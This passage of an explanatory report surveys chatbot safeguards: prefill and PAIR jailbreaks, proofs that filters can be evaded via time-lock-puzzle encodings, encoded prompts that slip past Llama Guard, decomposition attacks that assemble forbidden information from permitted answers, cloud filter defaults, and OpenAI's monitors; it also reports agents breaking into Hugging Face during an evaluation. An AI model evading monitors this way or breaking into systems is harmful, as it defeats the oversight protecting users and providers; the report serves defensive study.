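The researchers also tested all their other defences together, without the output filter. Twenty-three of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. A complete secret alone would have scored 0.30, so these leaks contained only other parts of the system prompt, such as the chatbot's assigned name. The other defences had some value in combination, although each had failed separately. The lead authors work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product.

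### Response editing

None of these studies measured how many jailbreaks a limit on response editing would stop. Luo and Han let the attacker control only one user message, so the attacker had no earlier reply to edit and couldn't add a prefill. The multi-turn attacks in *MT-JailBench* build on the chatbot's genuine replies, so a check for edited replies wouldn't stop them.

Yeo and colleagues tested a prefill attack, but not against their classifiers. Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request when asked plainly, but complied with 41% when the researchers supplied the start of a compliant answer. Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 56% under the same attack. Training the models to identify the user's intention before answering reduced both rates to 3%.

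A provider that rejected prefills would block this attack completely and leave the plain request, which failed every time. But the ban would not affect PAIR, which needs only ordinary prompts and succeeded on 88% of goals with Llama, so an attacker who can use both methods would choose PAIR.

A limit on response editing is difficult to rank against the other defences because its average effect depends on how many of the tested attacks use a prefill. A ban would have an average reduction of 20% if one of five attacks used a prefill, and 100% if all five did. A more useful test would let the attacker choose a method and measure how much the best success rate falls when the provider removes the ability to edit replies.

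## Could a better filter block every jailbreak?

Most filters tested so far let some attacks through, but that doesn't prove a better filter would too. Several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove that no filter can be perfect. Their proofs are about idealised chatbots and filters, so they apply to a real platform only to the extent that it fits their assumptions.

### Rules about what a text does

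In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about a text's form, such as a list of banned words, from rules about its meaning. Software can check form by searching the text. To show that meaning is harder to check, they apply Rice's theorem (1953) to computer programs written by chatbots. According to this theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

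Suppose the cinema forbids its chatbot from writing programs that print a film's ending. A customer asks for a program that does a long calculation and prints the ending only if the calculation finishes. To apply the rule, the filter must determine whether the calculation will ever finish, and no algorithm can do this for every calculation. Running the program may not give the answer, because a program still running after a year could finish later.

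Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give an exact condition for a perfect filter to exist in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. Let B be the set of forbidden texts, and suppose the chatbot can produce any finite text. A filter that blocks everything in B and nothing else exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text belongs to B. If B is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, because a list of exceptions could correct any filter that made only finitely many errors, and the corrected filter would then decide B, which no algorithm can do.

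This theorem doesn't strictly apply to real platforms, because they limit the length of a reply. Only a finite number of texts fit within the limit, and a finite set is always decidable. Exact checks are also possible for restricted models with inputs of fixed length, according to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). But this helps little in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ replies of 100 tokens, far too many to list.

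The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for ordinary users. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule and any pattern of ordinary use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks as small a share of ordinary replies as one likes. It allows only a finite list of permitted replies, long enough to cover nearly all ordinary use. This isn't a practical design, because there is no general method of building such filters for an undecidable rule.

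Attackers are different because they look for the errors. If a share α of all uses are attacks, a share σ of those succeed, and each success does at least λ of harm, the expected harm per use is at least

α × σ × λ

For example, if one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, a platform with a million conversations a day gives out ten forbidden answers daily. A low error rate on ordinary traffic doesn't reveal σ. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules about meaning specify a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker.

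Some useful rules are decidable, including the one enforced by the previous section's output filter, which searched for exact copies of secrets. Software can also enforce a ban on particular actions exactly if it observes every action and can stop it. The cinema can block a refund when a program attempts it, even though no filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever issue one.

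### Answers in a private code

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does apply to replies of limited length. They assume that the chatbot can follow any code the user specifies, and that a reply is forbidden if the user can decode it into something forbidden. Any harmless-looking reply could then encode a forbidden one, like the school tutor's "green, blue, green". A filter that reads only the reply can therefore be consistent only if it permits every reply or none.

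This conclusion depends on treating a possible code as a real one. A platform can instead block replies that are likely to be coded and accept some errors. It can also use an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and reply together. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such checks. They also note that chatbots don't follow complicated instructions perfectly, and Sharma and colleagues found that answers can become much less accurate when disguised.

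### Prompts that a faster filter can't recognise

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues ask how much computing power a filter needs. Prompt filters are usually much smaller than the chatbots they protect, and the paper's main theorem relies on this gap. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a chatbot and a way of writing harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the chatbot can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. If such a filter blocks 1% of the innocent prompts, it will also block about 1% of the harmful ones.

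The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that somebody can create quickly but that others can solve only with a long calculation. One design squares a number r repeatedly, t times in all, and keeps only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

With r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Dividing 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. A real puzzle uses an n so large that nobody else can find its factors. The assumption is that nobody can do the squarings much faster without the factors, even with many computers working at once.

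In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like random data, which programs that generate text use to choose their words, so the attacker can turn it into a prompt that looks innocent. The chatbot recovers the data from the wording, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request, but the filter has to allow or block the prompt before it could have solved the puzzle.

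The researchers designed the chatbot in this proof to look for hidden puzzles. The theorem proves that some chatbots can't be protected by a fast filter, but not that every chatbot has this weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem in concluding that there will always be a way past any filter.

Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body can't inspect a company's model, so its filter would have to work for every possible chatbot, including a badly behaved one. They also point out that theoretical weaknesses can become real. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed only theoretical. A company that trains its own chatbot has more reason than an outsider to think the chatbot contains no puzzle solver, although nobody can yet fully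 interpret a large model's internals.

The revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) adds a small experiment. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma, a smaller guard model. When the researchers encoded the prompts, between 66% and 88% got past Llama Guard, depending on the encoding. This is good evidence that simple encodings can defeat real filters, but it doesn't test the theorem, because a filter could learn these encodings. The percentages count every prompt that got past the filter, whether or not it would have produced a harmful answer.

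The main theorem doesn't apply to a prompt filter as powerful as the chatbot, because such a filter has time to solve the puzzle too. But it would also cost about as much to run as the chatbot, and somebody would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The 2025 version includes further proofs that apply even to much more powerful filters, but they assume the chatbot has a key that lets attackers send it secret messages. This would mainly be a concern for a platform if somebody had tampered with its model.

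### Harm that the filter can't calculate

The theorem on output filters is stronger in one way, because it covers filters with more computing power than the chatbot. It also lets the filter read both the prompt and the response. For every chatbot, Ball and colleagues construct another chatbot and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the new chatbot's harmful responses from the original's harmless ones. This proof also relies on time-lock puzzles, but here the chatbot hides the puzzle in its response and the measure of harm solves it.

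| | Prompt filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter reads | The prompt | The prompt and the response |
| What solves the puzzle | The chatbot | The measure of harm |
| Which filters fail | Those much faster than the chatbot | All efficient filters, including some more powerful than the chatbot |
| What would escape the proof | A filter about as powerful as the chatbot | A filter that can calculate the harm |

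Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients, where the harm may appear only once somebody carries it out. A jailbreak usually has a more obvious result. If a customer can read a film's ending in the chatbot's reply, a capable filter can probably recognise it too.

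The proof also allows an enormous amount of time for measuring harm. Solving the puzzle takes exponentially longer than writing the response, so a user who wanted to read the hidden message would have to wait just as long. An easier puzzle would be more useful to an attacker, who might spend an hour of computing time on one valuable answer, while a platform couldn't spend an hour on each of its millions of replies. But the chatbot would still have to be able to create the puzzle, and the platform could refuse to send replies it couldn't interpret, unless the puzzle was hidden in ordinary prose.

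Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe the construction as a covert channel, in which the chatbot hides a message that only the measure of harm can decode. By their definition, such a chatbot is faulty before anyone attacks it. They still think a good filter may need to be about as complex as the chatbot.

Experiments haven't yet established a minimum rate of harmful answers. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports that every model it tested still gave some harmful answers, even with filters that could query the model up to 64 times per prompt. But two of its three filters relied on simple signals, such as the words in a reply and its length, so a better filter might have reduced harmful answers much further.

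### Forbidden information from permitted answers

Even a filter that judged every message correctly could miss a user who combines permitted answers. Suppose the cinema holds a mystery screening, and its chatbot mustn't reveal the film. There are 40 possible films, all equally likely. A customer asks three questions in three separate conversations, then compares the answers with a public list of films.

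Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure what a user learns with

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability the user assigned to the correct answer at the beginning, and p₁ is the probability they assigned to it after the chatbot's replies. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Question | An ordinary reason to ask | Films left | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
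| What is the age rating? | Bringing a child | 16 | 0.06 |
| How long is the film? | Catching the last bus | 3 | 0.86 |
| Are there flashing lights? | Having epilepsy | 1 | 3.69 |

These questions contain nothing that a prompt filter should block, and the cinema wants its chatbot to answer them. The answers contain only an age rating, a running time and the word "yes", so there is nothing for an output filter or an exchange classifier to block either. Limiting response editing doesn't help, because the customer hasn't edited any responses. The film's name never appears in a conversation, because the customer works it out elsewhere.

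This method works only if the user knows which pieces to ask for and how to put them together, as Glukhov and colleagues note in the 2023 paper. The cinema's customer needs only a list of films, but a person without expertise may not know how to divide a technical task.

The 2024 paper tests whether another language model can do this work. Glukhov and colleagues had small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters put harmless-looking questions to a larger model, then use the answers on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. Llama Guard 3 checked the larger model's inputs and outputs. With one of the small models, average leakage on biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, the jailbreak that revises its requests. Llama Guard raised 0.34 flags per attack on the split questions, compared with 1.15 for PAIR. The advantage on chemistry wasn't statistically significant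 for that model. Choosing from a list of answers is also much easier than producing instructions that work.

A platform could limit the leakage by sometimes refusing to answer, and refusing more often when an answer might reveal more. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that guarantees such a limit also makes the chatbot less useful to harmless users. At the cinema, for example, some customers with epilepsy wouldn't find out whether the film was safe for them.

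### Monitoring across conversations

The cinema could instead keep a record of what each customer has learned and stop answering when the total passes a limit. The 2023 paper suggests user monitoring as one response to its results, and Anthropic already looks for patterns of misuse across conversations. Other researchers are working on similar tools, including *Magnet* (2026), which aims to detect misuse from the capabilities a user accumulates over several sessions.

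A filter that checks requests from several conversations together can work if the platform knows which conversations belong together. It would miss two friends who each asked some of the questions and compared notes. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks where the platform couldn't link all of an attacker's requests. No policy reliably stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of the harmless requests that asked for the same pieces of information. The researchers had chosen tasks that could be split into permitted requests, so the result doesn't show how many dangerous tasks can be split this way.

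Better identity checks would make conversations easier to link, but they would reduce privacy and access. The cinema would have to know who each customer was and keep their questions, including one that suggests a medical condition. People who couldn't or didn't want to prove their identity would lose the service. Some customers would also trigger the limit innocently, such as a parent with epilepsy who is bringing a child and has to catch the last bus.

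The provider of a general chatbot has a harder task than the cinema, which knows what its secret is and so can count the clues. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody can list every harmful purpose in advance. The provider's monitor would therefore have to detect a dangerous combination of answers that nobody had specified.

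## How do platforms set and combine these controls?

Many companies with a chatbot rent the model from a cloud provider, which also supplies prompt filters and output moderation. The company chooses which harms to screen for, how strict each filter should be, and whether to hold each reply until it has been checked. It also decides what the user sees after a block and which staff may change the settings. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer similar options, but their defaults differ widely.

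### What "medium" means

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, classifiers check both prompts and responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade the severity as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft rates a violent scene in a novel as low, for example, and terrorist propaganda as high.

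In its Bedrock service, Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the same words for a different quantity, the classifier's confidence that a text is harmful. Customers choose a filter strength. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that low strength blocks only text classified as harmful with high confidence, while high strength also blocks text classified as harmful with medium or low confidence.

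The Gemini API also filters content by the probability that it is unsafe, rather than by severity. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first may be rated more likely to be unsafe, although a developer might consider the second more severe.

To prevent the most harm, a filter would need both quantities:

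expected harm = P(text is harmful) × severity of the harm

A filter that uses only probability will block a message with a 90% chance of being a mild insult before one with a 20% chance of containing dangerous instructions. If the insult has a severity of 1 and the instructions have a severity of 10, the second message has the greater expected harm (2, compared with 0.9). Developers who use Gemini through Google Cloud can take severity into account. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the Google Cloud API blocks a response by default if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the chosen threshold.

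The labels are easy to misread. On Azure, "low" is the strictest threshold, because it blocks low-severity content and everything worse. On Bedrock, the strictest setting is "high". Microsoft's how-to guide describes Azure's "low" setting correctly, but its overview of guardrails calls it "least restrictive". A developer who relied on the overview and chose "high" to be safe would get the loosest filter that Microsoft allows without special approval.

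### The default settings

Azure's filters are on by default and block medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and responses. A separate detector checks prompts for jailbreaks.

On Bedrock, the customer has to create a guardrail first. According to the *Policy* page from Turbot, a cloud-management software company, the AWS console's default settings are medium strength for five types of harm in both prompts and responses, and high strength for attacks in the prompt.

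Google turns its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because it considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. An older version of Google's guide gave "Block some" as the default for many models. One code sample in the Google Cloud guide still lists medium as the default, so a developer who copied it could believe a filter was running when it wasn't.

Google also has built-in protections that developers can't disable. Its *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the severe harms they cover. The adjustable filters mainly deal with harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous activities, where a video game and a school may reasonably need different rules.

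| | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the levels measure | Severity | Confidence | Probability, or probability and severity on Google Cloud |
| Default for prompts | Block medium and high severity | None until the customer creates a guardrail, then medium strength in the console | Off |
| Default for responses | Same as prompts | Same as prompts | Off |
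| Jailbreak detector | On | High strength in the console's defaults | Off |
| Default for streamed replies | Check each chunk before sending it | Check each chunk before sending it | Send an error if a filter blocks the reply |
| Option to send text before the check finishes | Yes | Yes | None in the settings guide |
| Who can turn off the adjustable harm filters | Customers with Microsoft's approval | The customer | Any developer |

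A stricter threshold can block messages from the people a filter is meant to protect. Microsoft's low grade for self-harm includes personal accounts from people seeking professional help. Azure's default lets these messages through, but the strictest setting would stop them before the chatbot could respond. Less seriously, the cinema's chatbot could describe a horror film's plot under the default violence filter, but perhaps not under the strictest one.

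### Sending text before the check finishes

Azure and Bedrock normally hold each chunk of a streamed reply until the filter has checked it. Customers who find this too slow can choose an asynchronous mode, in which the user receives the text immediately and the filter checks it afterwards.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 250 tokens) of the forbidden content. That is about twice as much text as the fault in Anthropic's delivery code let through. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes no such limit. It states that Bedrock blocks later chunks once it identifies inappropriate content, and that this mode can't mask sensitive information.

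Microsoft recommends the faster, asynchronous mode for internal developer tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It advises developers who choose the asynchronous mode to have their software remove flagged text from the screen. Removing text after it has appeared does little to stop a jailbreak, as with DeepSeek's deleted answers.

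When Azure blocks content, the customer's software receives an error or a code that marks the reply as filtered, and the developer decides what to show the user. Bedrock sends a message that the customer can write. The Gemini API returns an error code and withholds the blocked content. Its codes distinguish prompts blocked as jailbreaks from those blocked as prohibited content, which helps developers find the cause of a false refusal. This distinction could also help an attacker work out which filter to evade, if the developer passes the code on to users.

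AWS's *Create your guardrail* notes that its filters don't check a model's reasoning, so a developer who displays the reasoning may show users text that the filter never examined. It also notes that blocked content appears as plain text in the customer's logs if logging is on. A message about a medical problem that sets off the filter may therefore go unanswered but still be recorded.

### Who can loosen the filters

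Any Azure customer can raise the threshold so that the filters block only high-severity content. Turning a harm filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and according to Microsoft's guide, it isn't currently possible to become one.

However, any customer can turn off the jailbreak detector. The harm filters still check the response after a jailbreak gets through, but they cover only four categories of harm. They won't detect other forbidden content, such as the ending of a film.

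An Azure customer's software can also override the usual filter configuration for a single request by naming a different one. For an agent, which is a chatbot that can operate other software, the agent's own guardrail completely replaces the model's. A strict setting on the model therefore gives no protection if somebody assigns a looser one to the agent.

AWS lets customers set different filter strengths for prompts and responses, or set any filter to "none". A rule from the security company Trend Micro, *Configure Content Filter Strength for Bedrock Guardrails*, recommends at least medium for both. In a large organisation, one team could weaken its filters without the security department noticing. AWS introduced a way for a central team to enforce the same guardrail across all the organisation's accounts in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*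 (2026).

On the Gemini API, the developer sets the thresholds in each request. Google Cloud lets any developer leave the filters off but, unusually, lets only some use the setting that blocks nothing and still returns the scores. A developer would need those scores to test a threshold before using it.

### OpenAI's two monitors

The developers of the most capable models also run checks that customers can't adjust. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced a two-stage version with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse websites and run software for the user. ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

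A fast classifier first decides whether an exchange is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a written list of categories and decides whether the user may see it. This is a cascade like Anthropic's, but the first stage only has to recognise the topic, which is easier than recognising harm. It can pass both a biology student and a would-be attacker to the reasoning model without refusing either.

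The system card for ChatGPT agent divides biological content into three categories. The first covers weapons assistance that has almost no legitimate use. The second, "high risk dual use", covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, even when the purpose is to develop a vaccine. The third covers general scientific explanations. A monitor that blocks the second category will block some medical research.

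OpenAI reported that the reasoning monitor caught 84% of cases in one test, and that safety training prevented bad responses to 88% and 97% of the inputs in two others. Multiplying the corresponding failure rates wouldn't give the combined failure rate, because the figures come from different test sets and layers may fail on the same cases, as Luo and Han's results showed.

OpenAI kept this design for GPT-5, released the following month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An output check can't undo a break-in, so before the release OpenAI described monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity, extra training to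 refuse harmful requests, and further protections against misuse.

OpenAI also said that, based on retrospective tests, its earlier safeguards for public products would have prevented the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Those safeguards weren't running during the incident, so the agents had no reason to evade them, and the tests are weaker evidence about an attacker who tries to. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its tests of the model's behaviour doesn't establish reliability across settings.

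### Action on the account

OpenAI's monitors also identify accounts for human review. OpenAI can ban a user who asks for dangerous biological information, and says it may report extreme cases to the police. In its threat model, the company assumes that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need to question the chatbot for weeks or months, which gives it many chances to notice. If each harmful request has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, and the requests are independent, a user who makes 60 of them has about a 95% chance of being banned.

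This is why account enforcement can work even when the filter misses most individual requests. But an attacker who has found a reliable jailbreak may never set off the monitor. OpenAI also lists multiple accounts, stolen accounts and returning banned users among the weaknesses that attackers might exploit.

According to Anthropic's help article *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company can temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, a step short of a ban. It can lift the filters after a period with few or no violations. The article acknowledges that these tools produce both false positives and false negatives.

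There is a statistical reason to treat these users differently. If a share π of a user's messages are harmful, and a filter catches a share c of the harmful messages but also blocks a share f of the harmless ones, the share of its blocks that are correct is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages (c) and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones (f). If a user sends one harmful message in 10,000, fewer than 1% of their blocked messages are harmful, but the share rises to about 48% for a user who sends one in 100. A filter too strict to apply to everyone may therefore be reasonable for the second user.

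The company doesn't know π, so it has to estimate it from earlier flags, some of which are false. Suppose a company applied stricter filters to users after three blocks in 100 conversations. If the errors were independent and as common as in Anthropic's 2025 tests (0.38% of ordinary conversations and 3.4% of chemistry ones), the rule would affect about 0.7% of ordinary users and 66% of chemists, though none had done anything wrong. The stricter filters would then block the chemists even more often.

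### Access for vetted professionals

A company can avoid this by identifying which users are chemists. In 2025, OpenAI opened a programme that gives approved life-science researchers a less restricted model. It planned to let a group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first, then expand defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Microsoft has a similar approval process for turning off Azure's filters, but it assesses companies rather than individual users.

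Vetting gives a platform evidence about the person asking, which can separate defenders from attackers. Both would word a question like "How does this flaw in a web server work?" identically, so even a better classifier may be unable to tell them apart from the text alone.

Vetting disadvantages legitimate users who can't get approval, such as an independent security researcher without an employer to vouch for them. A vetted account is also more valuable to steal, so the provider still needs to monitor vetted users, with rules that allow for their work.

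### Settings for teenagers

The right threshold can also depend on the user's age. Character.AI's ban on editing by minors relied on self-reported ages, but general chatbots have moved towards estimating age. In January 2026, OpenAI began to introduce age prediction in ChatGPT, based on signals such as when an account is active and how long it has existed. If the system classifies a user as probably under 18, or the result is inconclusive, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role-play. Adults wrongly placed under these limits can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Anthropic instead requires Claude's users to be adults.

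Age prediction adds a second classifier with its own false positives. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and the system identifies 90% of the minors but misclassifies 5% of the adults. The stricter settings would then apply to 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults. The other 10,000 minors would still have adult settings.

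California law regulates some of these replies. SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service, such as the cinema's. Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts may depend on how courts interpret the definition.

The operator of a companion chatbot must maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content for users of any age, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses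 or $1,000 per violation.

These duties concern what the chatbot produces, so output moderation is the most direct way to meet them. The law doesn't set a detection rate or threshold. The duty about sexual content depends on the operator knowing that the user is a minor, which could give a company a reason not to find out users' ages, although a company that already estimates them may have difficulty claiming ignorance.

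### Ten million harmless exchanges a day

Even a small error rate affects many people on a large service. If a platform handles 10 million harmless exchanges a day, the 0.38% rate from Anthropic's 2025 system would mean wrongly blocking 38,000 of them. At 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's final system with a probe flagged real traffic, the platform would block 5,000. The second rate may slightly overstate the errors, since some of the flagged traffic could have been harmful.

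Now suppose the platform also receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and blocks 95% of them.

| False refusal rate | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 950 | 2.4% | About 160 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 950 | 16% | About 20 |

The last column shows how many reviewers working eight-hour shifts the platform would need if every wrongly blocked user appealed and each appeal took two minutes. Even at the lower rate, most of the users the filter blocks have done nothing wrong, so it makes sense to word the refusal politely and suggest another way to ask.

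The average also doesn't show how errors vary with language as well as with the user's profession. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four harm categories on eight languages, and warns that accuracy and false positives may vary in others. When the filter stops a response by mistake, Microsoft still charges developers for the tokens the model had already generated.

### Appeals and missing figures

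A person whose message is blocked usually cannot appeal to the company that made the filter and has to complain to the chatbot's developer instead. Microsoft gives developers a feedback button for filtering problems and tells those with persistent false positives to contact support. Account bans are more serious, and companies handle them more formally. Anthropic lets banned users appeal and publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed.

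Users can also struggle to know what to appeal against. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Mujtaba (2026) complained that a medical booking service kept refusing harmless requests, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest. The refusal was an ordinary apology, whereas Azure's filter returns an error or a special code. The model itself had therefore probably refused, and changing the filter would not have helped.

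The settings guides from all three cloud providers omit the figures a customer most needs, which are how many attacks each threshold stops and how many harmless messages it blocks. AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content, but customers can't predict their own results from a maximum, and the figure is of little use without a false refusal rate. OpenAI withholds some details of its safeguards because they could help attackers. That is a sound reason to keep an exact threshold secret, but publishing the false refusal rate for chemistry or medicine would reveal much less.

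Customers can measure part of this themselves. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the filter records what it would have blocked without blocking it. The cinema could estimate its false refusals fairly well from a week of ordinary traffic, but it would learn little about jailbreaks, because a small business may not receive a single serious attack in that time.
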